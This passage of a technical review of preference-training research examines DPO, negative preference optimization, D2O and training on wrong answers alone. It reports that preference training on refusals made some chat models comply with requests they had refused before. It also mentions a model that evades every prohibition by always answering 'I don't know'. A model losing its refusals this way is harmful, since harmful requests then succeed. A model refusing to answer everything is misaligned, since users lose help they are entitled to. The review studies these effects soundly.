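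The comparison isn't entirely fair. The filtered set contained only about 18 pairs, fewer than the batch size of 32, so the models probably had much less training than on the full set. That could explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they increased. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals drop again. The comparison doesn't include a random subset of the same size, which would have shown how much the CHES scores mattered. The learning rate for the pairs from other models was also a fifth of the rate for the original pairs, which may have made that remedy look gentler.

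Ren and Sutherland's remedy, adding rejected responses to SFT, helps when those responses are too unlikely. The chat models in the refusal experiment had a different problem, since they had written both responses themselves. Their failure shows that on-policy data doesn't guarantee that the removed probability will go somewhere harmless. Such data can even make the problem worse if a model is so consistent that its two responses barely differ in the quality developers care about.

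### Telling harmless from harmful displacement

Researchers have to look at what the model now writes to tell whether displacement did harm. This is easy for refusals, because a judge can classify almost any response as refusing or complying. It is much harder for ordinary requests, which have many acceptable answers that differ in several ways at once. Razin and colleagues extend their theorem to longer responses, but say that it is generally difficult to describe which kinds of response will gain probability.

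They suspect that displacement is often harmless in training for general helpfulness, because DPO has improved many models' ability to follow instructions. Ren and Sutherland's win rates support this, as do the higher reward scores that Tajwar and colleagues measured for a Pythia model whose chosen responses had become less probable. Both responses in a pair can become less probable while the responses the model writes improve. These averages can hide rare failures, though. A model that follows most instructions better may also have started to comply with a few that it used to refuse.

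## Training on rejected responses alone

A model trained with DPO can improve even as the chosen responses become less probable, so it may not need them at all. Several groups have tested this by training only on rejected responses.

### Why the downward push needs a limit

The simplest of these methods is gradient ascent, which reverses SFT by lowering the log-probability of an unwanted response at each step. Like unlikelihood training, it lacks the weight that shrinks DPO's updates as training proceeds, so it keeps changing the parameters at full strength long after the model has stopped producing the response. The model uses the same parameters for all other text, so these changes damage its other outputs too.

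Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They studied unlearning, which aims to remove particular training data, such as private or copyrighted text, from a model. Their main benchmark, TOFU, has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They started from a Llama-2 chat model that had learned about all 200 and tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. With gradient ascent, the model's general ability soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish. On the 1% task, the method came closest to its goal at the sixth step and then got much worse.

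Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), is the DPO loss with the chosen response deleted:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma(-\beta\,\Delta_l)$$

As before, $\Delta_l$ is the change in the rejected response's log-probability relative to the reference model. NPO's gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by the weight $2\sigma(\beta\Delta_l)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this weight is 1 at the start, 0.24 after the log-probability has fallen by 20, and 0.013 after it has fallen by 50. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

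In one respect, NPO is more conservative than DPO. DPO's weight depends on the margin between the two responses, so it stays the same if both lose the same amount of log-probability. NPO's weight depends only on how far the rejected response's log-probability has fallen.

NPO slows the drift but doesn't stop it. For a simple logistic classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO, because the weight shrinks exponentially as the log-probability falls. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a gradient of constant length, training for ten times as many steps lowers the log-probability by only about 23 more.

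On the 5% task, only the NPO methods produced a model that a statistical test could not distinguish from one trained without the forgotten authors. On the 10% task, only NPO combined with SFT on the data to be kept achieved this while largely preserving general ability. The bounded push was therefore enough for the smaller task, but the larger one also needed positive examples. Up to a point, the SFT term even improved the forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts.

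Unlearning is an unusually favourable test of negative-only training, because the goal is to remove knowledge from the model. The best model gave fluent, false answers when asked about the authors it had been trained to forget. That counts as success on TOFU, but a developer who wants a helpful model also needs the new answers to be good.

### Anchors that the model writes itself

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, had such a developer in mind. They argue that people recognise harmful responses more reliably than good ones, and they found that the chosen responses in safety datasets were often barely less harmful than the rejected ones. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), therefore discards the human-chosen responses. In their place it uses several responses written by the model itself, which serve as anchors:

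$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{D2O}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i \;-\; \alpha\,\Delta_l\Big)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in the log-probability of the $i$-th anchor, $K$ is the number of anchors, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two sides. The general version allows separate reference models for the anchors and the rejected response, but the experiments used the original model for both. Averaging over many anchors limits the influence of one bad anchor.

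Duan and colleagues used 11 anchors and set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.1. With these settings, the loss has the same form as DPO's, with an average over the anchors replacing the chosen response. D2O is negative-only in that people label only bad responses, but its loss here pushes the anchors up with the same total weight as it pushes the rejected response down.

They trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Two reward models scored harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better), and GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the original Alpaca's:

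| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent on rejected responses | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| NPO-style loss on rejected responses | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| SFT on self-generated responses | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.7% |
| DPO on human pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO, self-generated against rejected | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
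| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| D2O with uninstructed anchors | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

A win rate below 50% doesn't mean that a model usually lost, because ties were common.

The NPO-style loss did about as well as DPO on human pairs by all three measures, so on this dataset the human-chosen responses added almost nothing to what the model learned from the rejected ones. This supports Duan and colleagues' complaint about noisy positive labels, but it may not hold for datasets whose chosen responses are better.

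Good responses generated by the model itself helped. SFT on these responses reduced harmfulness by 2.80 points, and the NPO-style loss on rejected responses reduced it by 2.27. D2O, which uses both kinds of response, reduced it by 5.63. The two kinds seem to contribute roughly equally. SFT on the self-generated responses also cut the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 38.6 to 27.0, while D2O left it unchanged.

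Duan and colleagues also added instructions when they sampled the anchors from Alpaca. A person wrote these instructions, which describe what to do, and some told the model to behave morally. Without them, the harmfulness score barely changed, and the result was worse than with no anchors. Presumably the uninstructed anchors were often harmful, so the loss was making similar responses both more and less likely.

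### Credit for the rejected responses in image models

In *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that, for models that answer questions about images, preference training beats further SFT mainly because it includes rejected responses. Part of their argument uses the ratio of derivatives from Feng and colleagues, which can't support the conclusion because it depends on the choice of units, but the paper's experiments are more informative.

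They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. One model went through further SFT on the reference answers. Another went through DPO with those answers as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. A third used their new method, negative supervised fine-tuning (nSFT). The total improvement in points across eight benchmarks was:

| Dataset | Further SFT | DPO | nSFT |
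|---|---|---|---|
| OCRVQA | +1.1 | +2.3 | +14.4 |
| TextCaps | +1.0 | +7.9 | +16.2 |
| LLaVA-150k | +3.7 | +4.8 | +18.7 |

DPO beat SFT on all three datasets, although both trained on the same good responses. But DPO also uses a reference model to limit unnecessary changes, which ordinary SFT does not. When Zhu and colleagues gave SFT a penalty for drifting from the original model, the gap between SFT and a version of DPO shrank by more than half on three benchmarks. Some of the advantage they credit to negative supervision therefore probably comes from staying close to the original model.

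The success of nSFT doesn't show that a model can learn from rejected responses alone either. For longer descriptions, GPT-4 compares the model's answer with the reference answer, finds the mistakes and writes new questions and answers about them. If the model mistook a travel book for a recipe book, the new data includes "Is this a travel book?" with the answer "Yes". The model then trains on these answers through ordinary SFT, so it still learns from positive examples, though its mistakes determine what they are about.

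One of Zhu and colleagues' smaller results fits the idea of avoidance better. They had GPT-4 grade answers to held-out questions for accuracy and looked separately at each model's ten best and ten worst. On each dataset, one of the two DPO models had the highest average for its ten worst answers, while nSFT had the highest or joint-highest average for its ten best. They infer that DPO mostly removes the worst responses. Ten answers per dataset is a small sample, though, and the differences were often less than a point on a ten-point scale.

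### Learning mathematics from wrong answers

The most impressive results for negative-only training come from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. Usually, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Positive sample reinforcement uses only the correct solutions, and negative sample reinforcement uses only the wrong ones.

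They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight solutions per problem in each round. For comparison, they also trained it with PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which both use correct and wrong solutions. GRPO scores each solution relative to the others for the same problem.

Their measure, Pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem has a 2% chance of success, the model will almost always fail on one attempt but has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while Pass@256 measures whether the model can still find a solution at all. These were the percentages for 1 and 256 attempts:

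| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |

With one attempt, training on wrong solutions alone gave nearly the same accuracy as PPO and GRPO. With 256 attempts, it was the only one of the four methods that never scored below the original model. Training on correct solutions alone lowered the model's MATH accuracy at 256 attempts by 5.7 points, because the model concentrated on solutions it had already found. The AIME figures deserve less weight because the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

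### How probability reaches the right answer

Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the same rule that produces the squeezing effect: pushing down one token raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The outcome is different when the rejected token has a high probability. Suppose a model gives four final answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first is wrong. A push of size one against the first answer's log-probability changes the probabilities to 0.32, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.06. If the second answer is correct, the model is now most likely to give the correct answer, although that answer was never labelled correct in training.

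If the third answer is the correct one, this step mostly raises the probability of another wrong answer. The model will then write that answer more often, and training will push it down in turn, eliminating the model's most likely wrong answers one by one. This depends on fresh on-policy data, because a fixed set of rejected responses doesn't change as the model's mistakes change.

Squeezing is less of a danger here than in DPO on off-policy pairs, because the model seldom samples unlikely wrong answers. Updates on a problem also stop once the model no longer gets it wrong.

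Elimination works only if the correct answer is already among the alternatives, and Zhu and colleagues say that the method refines existing knowledge rather than teaching new behaviour. Their second model, Qwen3-4B, illustrates this. In thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering, it solves 94.5% of MATH problems on the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Training on wrong solutions alone brought it to 94.0% and GRPO brought it to 93.9%, while training on correct solutions alone brought no improvement. Penalising mistakes was enough to bring out an ability the model already had.

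*Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) suggests that training on rejected responses alone may sometimes create new abilities. It describes a way of training models to avoid flawed reasoning, and its case study includes correct solutions that never appeared in the original model's output. However, the original model might have produced those solutions if it had been sampled more, so this doesn't establish that the abilities are new.

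### Attempts to repeat the result

Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, whose performance declined noticeably when negative-only training went on for hundreds of steps. Later work found that both the choice of model and the length of training matter.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models, with a different set of problems and 300 training steps. The outcome depended heavily on the model:

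| Starting model | Wrong solutions only | Correct solutions only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improves, but less than with both | Improves, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | No steady progress, some garbled text | Guesses answers without reasoning |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning gets worse | Reasoning gets worse |

Zhu and colleagues had their main success with the first of these models, which had seen a lot of mathematical reasoning before this training. Even on this model, training on wrong solutions only matched the standard method at 32 attempts. Tang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of solution are necessary. When they varied the relative weight of the two on this model, validation results were best with correct solutions weighted half as much as wrong ones.

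The garbled text can be consistent with the claim that probability flows to plausible alternatives, though the two seem to conflict. If a model never finds the correct answer to a problem, training lowers the probability of its favoured answers one after another, and nonsense becomes relatively more likely. A purely negative loss provides no signal that the reasonable options have run out.

Keeping a little of the positive signal may not prevent the later decline. Zhu and colleagues cut the weight of correct solutions to a tenth instead of removing them, and reported good results without the decline. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, made the same cut within GRPO, also on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and MATH. Their model beat ordinary GRPO at Pass@k on all three benchmarks and matched the original model at 256 attempts, but they warn that such training can collapse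 in its later stages.

Their theory helps to explain both the benefit and the danger. In a simplified model with a separate score for each solution, the score of a solution $b$ that the model did not sample changes by

$$-\eta\, C\, \pi_b$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi_b$ is the solution's probability and $C$ is the sum of the weights on the sampled solutions. Ordinary GRPO makes the positive and negative weights cancel, so $C$ is zero and unsampled solutions get no direct push. When the negative weights dominate, $C$ is negative and every unsampled solution's score rises. That encourages the model to try something new. It also gives the largest push to whatever the model already favours, whether right or wrong, and Yu and colleagues attribute the instability to confident wrong solutions displacing correct ones.

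The kind of mistake seems to matter as well. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. That makes sense if the model learns by elimination, since it gains little from ruling out an answer it would hardly ever give.

### Are prohibitions easier to teach than preferences?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that results like these have a common cause. What makes a response better depends on who is asking, what they know and what they want, and each quality of a response affects how much the others matter. No finite set of comparisons can fully describe this. Cheng treats errors and violations, by contrast, as separate, finite in number and checkable one at a time. Each new prohibition only removes responses from the permitted set, and Cheng claims that after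 enough prohibitions, almost any remaining response is acceptable.

The argument draws on Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a general claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it. Cheng also uses the argument to explain sycophancy. People who compare responses tend to favour those that agree with them, so a model trained on comparisons learns to agree, whereas a rule against false statements doesn't have this bias.

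*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* is a position paper with no experiments, so it relies on the methods it cites for evidence. None of them clearly shows that rejected responses alone are enough for preference training. D2O also needs anchors and instructions. NPO succeeds at a different task, making a model forget. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which the paper also cites, uses responses labelled desirable as well as undesirable.

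Negative sample reinforcement uses only wrong answers. But a program that can identify a wrong answer in mathematics can identify a right one just as easily, so this case has no contrast between vague preferences and clear prohibitions. Training on correct solutions did worse at 256 attempts because it made the model's solutions less varied, not because "correct" was hard to define.

Ordinary preference data fits the theory even less well. A rejected response may only have lost to a better one, and lowering its probability then doesn't teach the model a prohibition. Cheng would agree that asking which response is better is different from asking what is wrong with one. DPO datasets mostly contain answers to the first question, so the theory can't explain what models learn from the rejected responses in them.

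Training a model against one response also differs from adding a rule to a list, because the gradient step changes the probability of many other responses, while a new rule leaves the existing ones intact. These changes can reopen what Cheng calls a closed region. When Razin and colleagues trained chat models to prefer some refusals to others, the models began to comply with requests they had previously refused.

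A model might follow every rule on a list of prohibitions and still give unacceptable responses. Cheng's examples include rules against writing malware, inventing citations, revealing private data and contradicting established facts. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" breaks none of them. Some prohibitions also depend on context as much as preferences do. For example, whether a chemistry explanation is dangerous can depend on how detailed it is and who is asking.

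Cheng's other main example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model critique and revise its own responses according to written principles. Cheng describes these principles as mainly prohibitions, but that description doesn't fit the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. Most of it explains values and the reasons for them, and it reserves firm rules for certain high-stakes cases. A leading example of the prohibition-based approach has therefore moved towards explaining what a model should do, though this doesn't show which approach works better.

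Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and an appropriate tone may be hard to define through prohibitions. Cheng therefore proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and preferences for the rest. One of the D2O experiments fits this division. When Duan and colleagues added high-quality positive examples to the training of a small Phi-3 model, its harmfulness score barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, but its helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78.

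## What the chosen responses contribute

A model can get better at mathematics from its wrong answers alone, but ordinary preference data also contains chosen responses. To find out what these add, researchers have tracked the positive and negative terms of the update throughout training, and have varied the quality of one response in each pair while holding the other fixed.

### Which term moves the model towards its final answers

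Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then had the trained model answer questions from HH-RLHF. They used those answers to represent the result of training. Every 1,000 steps, they calculated whether each term of the update made those answers more or less likely.

Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the final answers' average log-probability, and let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses, as before. A small DPO step on one pair changes the final answers' log-probability by about

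$$C\big(\langle g_f, g_w\rangle - \langle g_f, g_l\rangle\big)$$

If the first inner product is 3 and the second is 1, the positive term contributes +3 and the negative term −1. The step still brings the model closer to its final answers, but by less than the positive term alone would. The two terms are likely to oppose each other in this way whenever the chosen and rejected gradients are similar.

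The two terms changed roles during the run:

| Training steps | Positive term | Negative term |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 3,500 | Towards the final answers | Away from them |
| About 3,500 to 5,500 | Towards | Towards |
| After about 5,500 | Away | Towards |

Together, the two terms moved the model towards its final answers throughout the run. The chosen responses set the direction at the beginning, so the idea that DPO teaches avoidance fits the later part of the run much better.

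The positive term's gradient stayed larger than the negative term's throughout, so a fading gradient does not explain why the positive term lost its lead. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that after enough training, making the chosen responses even more likely no longer helps with new questions. When they repeated the measurement with the model's answers to its training prompts, the terms no longer swapped roles. This supports their explanation, but HH-RLHF questions also differ in kind from UltraFeedback prompts, so the model may have learned a style that suits only one of them rather than memorised particular responses. They also suggest that the negative term takes over through the squeezing effect, but they did not test this directly.

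### What happens without one of the terms

The measurement treats the finished model's answers as the goal, whether or not they are good, so a term that pulls away from those answers might be improving the model. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing each term at the stage when it was pulling away. In one run they left out the negative term for the first 3,000 steps, and in another they continued from step 6,000 without the positive term.

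Both changes made training worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that the negative term keeps the model from relying too heavily on the chosen responses early in training, and that the positive term later keeps the negative term from damaging the model.

They also tried a gradual handover, replacing the margin in the DPO loss with

$$(1-\lambda)\,\Delta_w - \lambda\,\Delta_l$$

where $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 between two chosen training steps. The loss therefore starts with only the positive term and ends with only the negative one. The positive term alone brought a limited improvement, and mixing in the negative term brought more. Once the negative term dominated, performance usually declined. With the best settings for each method, these were the win rates against the SFT model:

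| Model | DPO | Gradual handover |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 76.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.7% | 69.5% |

The handover has two extra settings to tune, so part of its advantage may come from more chances to find a good combination. The decline at the end of many runs is harder to dismiss and resembles the late decline in negative-only training on mathematics.

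In PPO, the positive term covers tokens that did better than expected, and the negative term covers those that did worse. Throughout training, the positive term moved the model towards its final answers and the negative term opposed this movement. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the positive term sets the targets while the negative term keeps the model exploring alternatives. When they weakened the negative term slightly and for short periods, the win rate rose from 56.0% to 56.9% for Pythia and from 57.1% to 61.2% for Qwen. Weakening it more, or for longer, made the results worse.

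The two terms in PPO almost cancelled, leaving a total slightly below zero. That is odd, because the final answers presumably became more likely at some point for the model to end up giving them. The calculation ignores how the optimiser adjusts and averages its steps, so such small values don't mean much.

### Better chosen responses against the same rejected ones

A more direct test is to change the data. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, collected five responses to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3 SFT, with DPO on different pairings. Their main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares responses with those of a GPT-4 model. The scores here are win rates with a correction for length, because judges tend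 to favour longer responses:

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Replacing the best chosen response with a low-quality one lowered performance by 10.7 points, while replacing the worst rejected response with a high-quality one lowered it by 2.9. If the model had mainly learned what to avoid, changing the rejected response should have had the larger effect.

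The difference was much smaller on other benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, changing either response moved the score by less than two points. The quality of the chosen responses therefore mostly affects how much a judge likes the model's conversational answers.

In these pairings, a better chosen response also widened the quality gap between the two responses. Pan and colleagues separated the two effects with further datasets. When they improved the chosen responses but kept the gap about the same, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When they kept the same chosen responses and widened the gap by making the rejected ones worse, it rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Keeping the gap about the same meant improving the rejected responses too, so the larger gain came even though training steered the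 model away from better text.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with on-policy data. They sampled hundreds of responses per prompt from each of four models, scored them with a reward model and picked pairs at set distances from the average score. The results here are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the best of 400 responses as the chosen one. The model's win rate before training was 23.8%.

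| Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below average | 49.1% |
| One below average | 48.3% |
| Average | 48.2% |
| One above average | 42.3% |
| Two above average | 28.4% |

As the rejected response, an average response worked almost as well as a poor one. The very worst response was a bad choice, although it gave the widest gap from the chosen response. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. The worst responses may also be too unusual to teach the model much about its ordinary mistakes.

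Xiao and colleagues then used the worst of five samples as the rejected response and the best response from a growing pool as the chosen one. As the pool grew from 5 to 200 samples, all four models improved, though Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly at the end. When they took both the best and the worst response from the growing pool, more samples did not reliably help.

### When the negative term cancels itself

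DPO nearly reduces to imitating the chosen responses when these stay fixed, the rejected responses are random samples from the model as it trains, and $\beta$ is small. Pan and colleagues show that the gradient is then close to that of SFT on the chosen responses plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

This is because random samples push each response down and up by equal amounts on average. For example, a model might give three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Half the time, training samples the first answer and lowers its score by 0.5. The other half, it samples another answer, and lowering that answer's score raises the first answer's score by 0.5. These changes cancel, as do those for the other two answers. In DPO, the changes don't cancel exactly because the weight on each pair varies with the margin, and that variation produces the drift penalty.

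With the best UltraFeedback responses, SFT scored 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and this online form of DPO scored 37.6%. On four other benchmarks, their scores were within a point of each other. Using random samples of the model's own output as rejected responses therefore added little.

But rejected responses can still matter. Ordinary DPO with the same chosen responses and the worst rejected ones beat SFT on all five benchmarks. The gain was only 0.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, but 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The cancellation argument doesn't apply to this comparison, because the rejected responses were not random samples from the model. It also doesn't apply when a reward model picks the worst of several samples.

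### Gains from pairs of weak responses

If DPO only imitated the chosen responses, it could not improve a model that already writes better ones. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that it can. They removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, and then trained two Llama models on what remained. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

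| Model | Before | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Training the two models to imitate the weaker models' best responses made both worse, but training them to prefer those responses to even weaker ones made both slightly better, so the useful information must have been in the difference between the better and worse responses.

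A simpler experiment makes the mechanism easier to see. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct put an average of 5.9 bold section headings in its responses. Geng and colleagues trained it on responses with two or three:

| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

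SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in the examples. DPO increased the number far beyond that of any response in the data, until the model was turning almost every word into a heading. The model had learned that more headings were better, rather than to write three or to avoid writing two, and nothing in the pairs indicated where to stop.

The same approach works for general training. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3 SFT on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the rejected one. The average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge, gave 63.0.

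This result conflicts with Pan and colleagues' view that the quality of the chosen responses limits how well the trained model can perform. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scores only 17.8% on AlpacaEval 2, yet the model trained to prefer its responses reached 36.1%. Pan and colleagues got about the same score from the same starting model using the best of five responses.

Better chosen responses still helped until they were about as good as the starting model's own, but further improvement added little. Geng and colleagues trained on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance improved as the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairs with much weaker chosen responses, from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, helped less than expected for their gap.

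Two pairings made the model worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. The log-probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this fall is especially harmful here because both responses are much better than what the model would write, so training makes good behaviour less likely.

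### Why a difference can carry more than a target

Pan and colleagues derive a formula that helps to explain this. Suppose that the chosen responses to a prompt follow a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently follow $\pi_l$. With enough data and a model flexible enough to fit it, DPO leads to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

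A response gains probability when it is chosen more often than it is rejected, however often it appears. Suppose that the rejected responses come from the reference model, which gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the same answers have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 among the chosen responses. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model matches the chosen distribution exactly. Pan and colleagues use this case to argue that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve.

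But with the more common $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power. The third answer then has a probability of 99.98%, although it makes up only half of the chosen responses. DPO exaggerates the difference between the two distributions instead of copying either one. The formula can't predict the 81 headings, because no response in the data had that many. The model also had to generalise to produce them.

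Geng and colleagues prove that the difference between two teachers can be enough to improve a student in a much simpler setting, where all three sort random points into two classes. Training raises the probability of the stronger teacher's label and lowers that of the weaker teacher's. Each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. On average, training moves the student along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's. Since the stronger teacher is closer to the correct direction, part of this movement is always toward it.

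Suppose one teacher is right 60% of the time, another 53%, and the student 80%. Imitating either teacher would hurt the student, but training on the difference between them can help. The teachers' errors also affect the update, but in a space with many dimensions they are unlikely to align with the student's errors. Training must stop early enough, because the student would eventually learn the teachers' errors too.

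With only two classes, rejecting one label is the same as endorsing the other, so the positive and negative terms have the same effect whenever the teachers disagree. The proof therefore doesn't show that either the chosen or the rejected response contributes more.

### Differences that nobody meant to teach

A model that learns the difference between two responses may learn every difference, including those unrelated to quality. To check this, Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, had GPT-4o mini name the three most prominent differences between the chosen and rejected responses in 200 training pairs, and then between a model's answers to new prompts before and after DPO. The possible differences included relevant ones, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and irrelevant ones, such as tone or sarcasm.

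In the run examined most closely, on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the differences between the chosen and rejected responses had a similar distribution to the differences between the trained model and its earlier version. Features that appeared often in the first set also tended to appear often in the second, including features that were irrelevant.

The choice of preferred response can determine whether DPO improves a model. Huang and Goyal paired responses from Gemma-2-9B-IT with responses from the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct. When a reward model chose the better response in each pair, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 14.2% to 20.0%. When they used the same responses but always labelled Gemma's as better, DPO lowered the score to 10.3%. These labels consistently favoured Gemma's style, including its greater use of emojis, and the trained model picked up some of that style.

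Geng and colleagues also always favoured the stronger model's response, but got good results. They paired models from the same family, which probably differ less in style. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of their labels. In Huang and Goyal's data, only about 70% of the responses the reward model preferred came from Gemma.

Huang and Goyal therefore propose choosing pairs with a large difference in reward but few differences overall. When they selected Gemma and Mistral pairs this way, the same Llama model's score rose to 24.5%, although they also had more responses to choose from. The feature analysis can't show whether a model moves towards the chosen style or away from the rejected one, since both would produce the same contrast.

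### Imitation and preference data on the same budget

Developers who can afford only a limited number of examples must choose between demonstrations for SFT and pairs for preference training. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) compared different mixtures of the two in over 1,000 training runs with 100 to 20,000 examples, counting each demonstration or preference pair as one example. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics.

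With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. As the budget grew, the best mixtures contained more preference data. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT worked as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. Pairs may also be cheaper to obtain, since a preference label cost about half as much as a demonstration when Raghavendra and colleagues generated mathematics data with GPT-4o.

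Preference training without SFT brought little or no improvement on any task in smaller models. Larger models eventually improved at summarisation and instruction following, but only modestly at mathematics. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT before preference training improved results by 15 to 20% on tests such as GSM8K.

A manual check of 50 responses per model suggests why. The original Llama model often answered mathematics problems with a single word or phrase. After DPO alone, it reasoned step by step more often but rarely followed the required format. A small amount of SFT taught it the format, and DPO could then improve its responses. Raghavendra's summary of the work says that SFT teaches the style of reasoning and preference training makes the reasoning more accurate.

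The training data for DPO already contained the required format, so the model had examples of what to do. But the margin between the chosen and rejected responses can grow while both remain very unlikely. Lowering $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the reference model, helped slightly, but a few hundred demonstrations helped much more.

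## Loss functions that protect the chosen response

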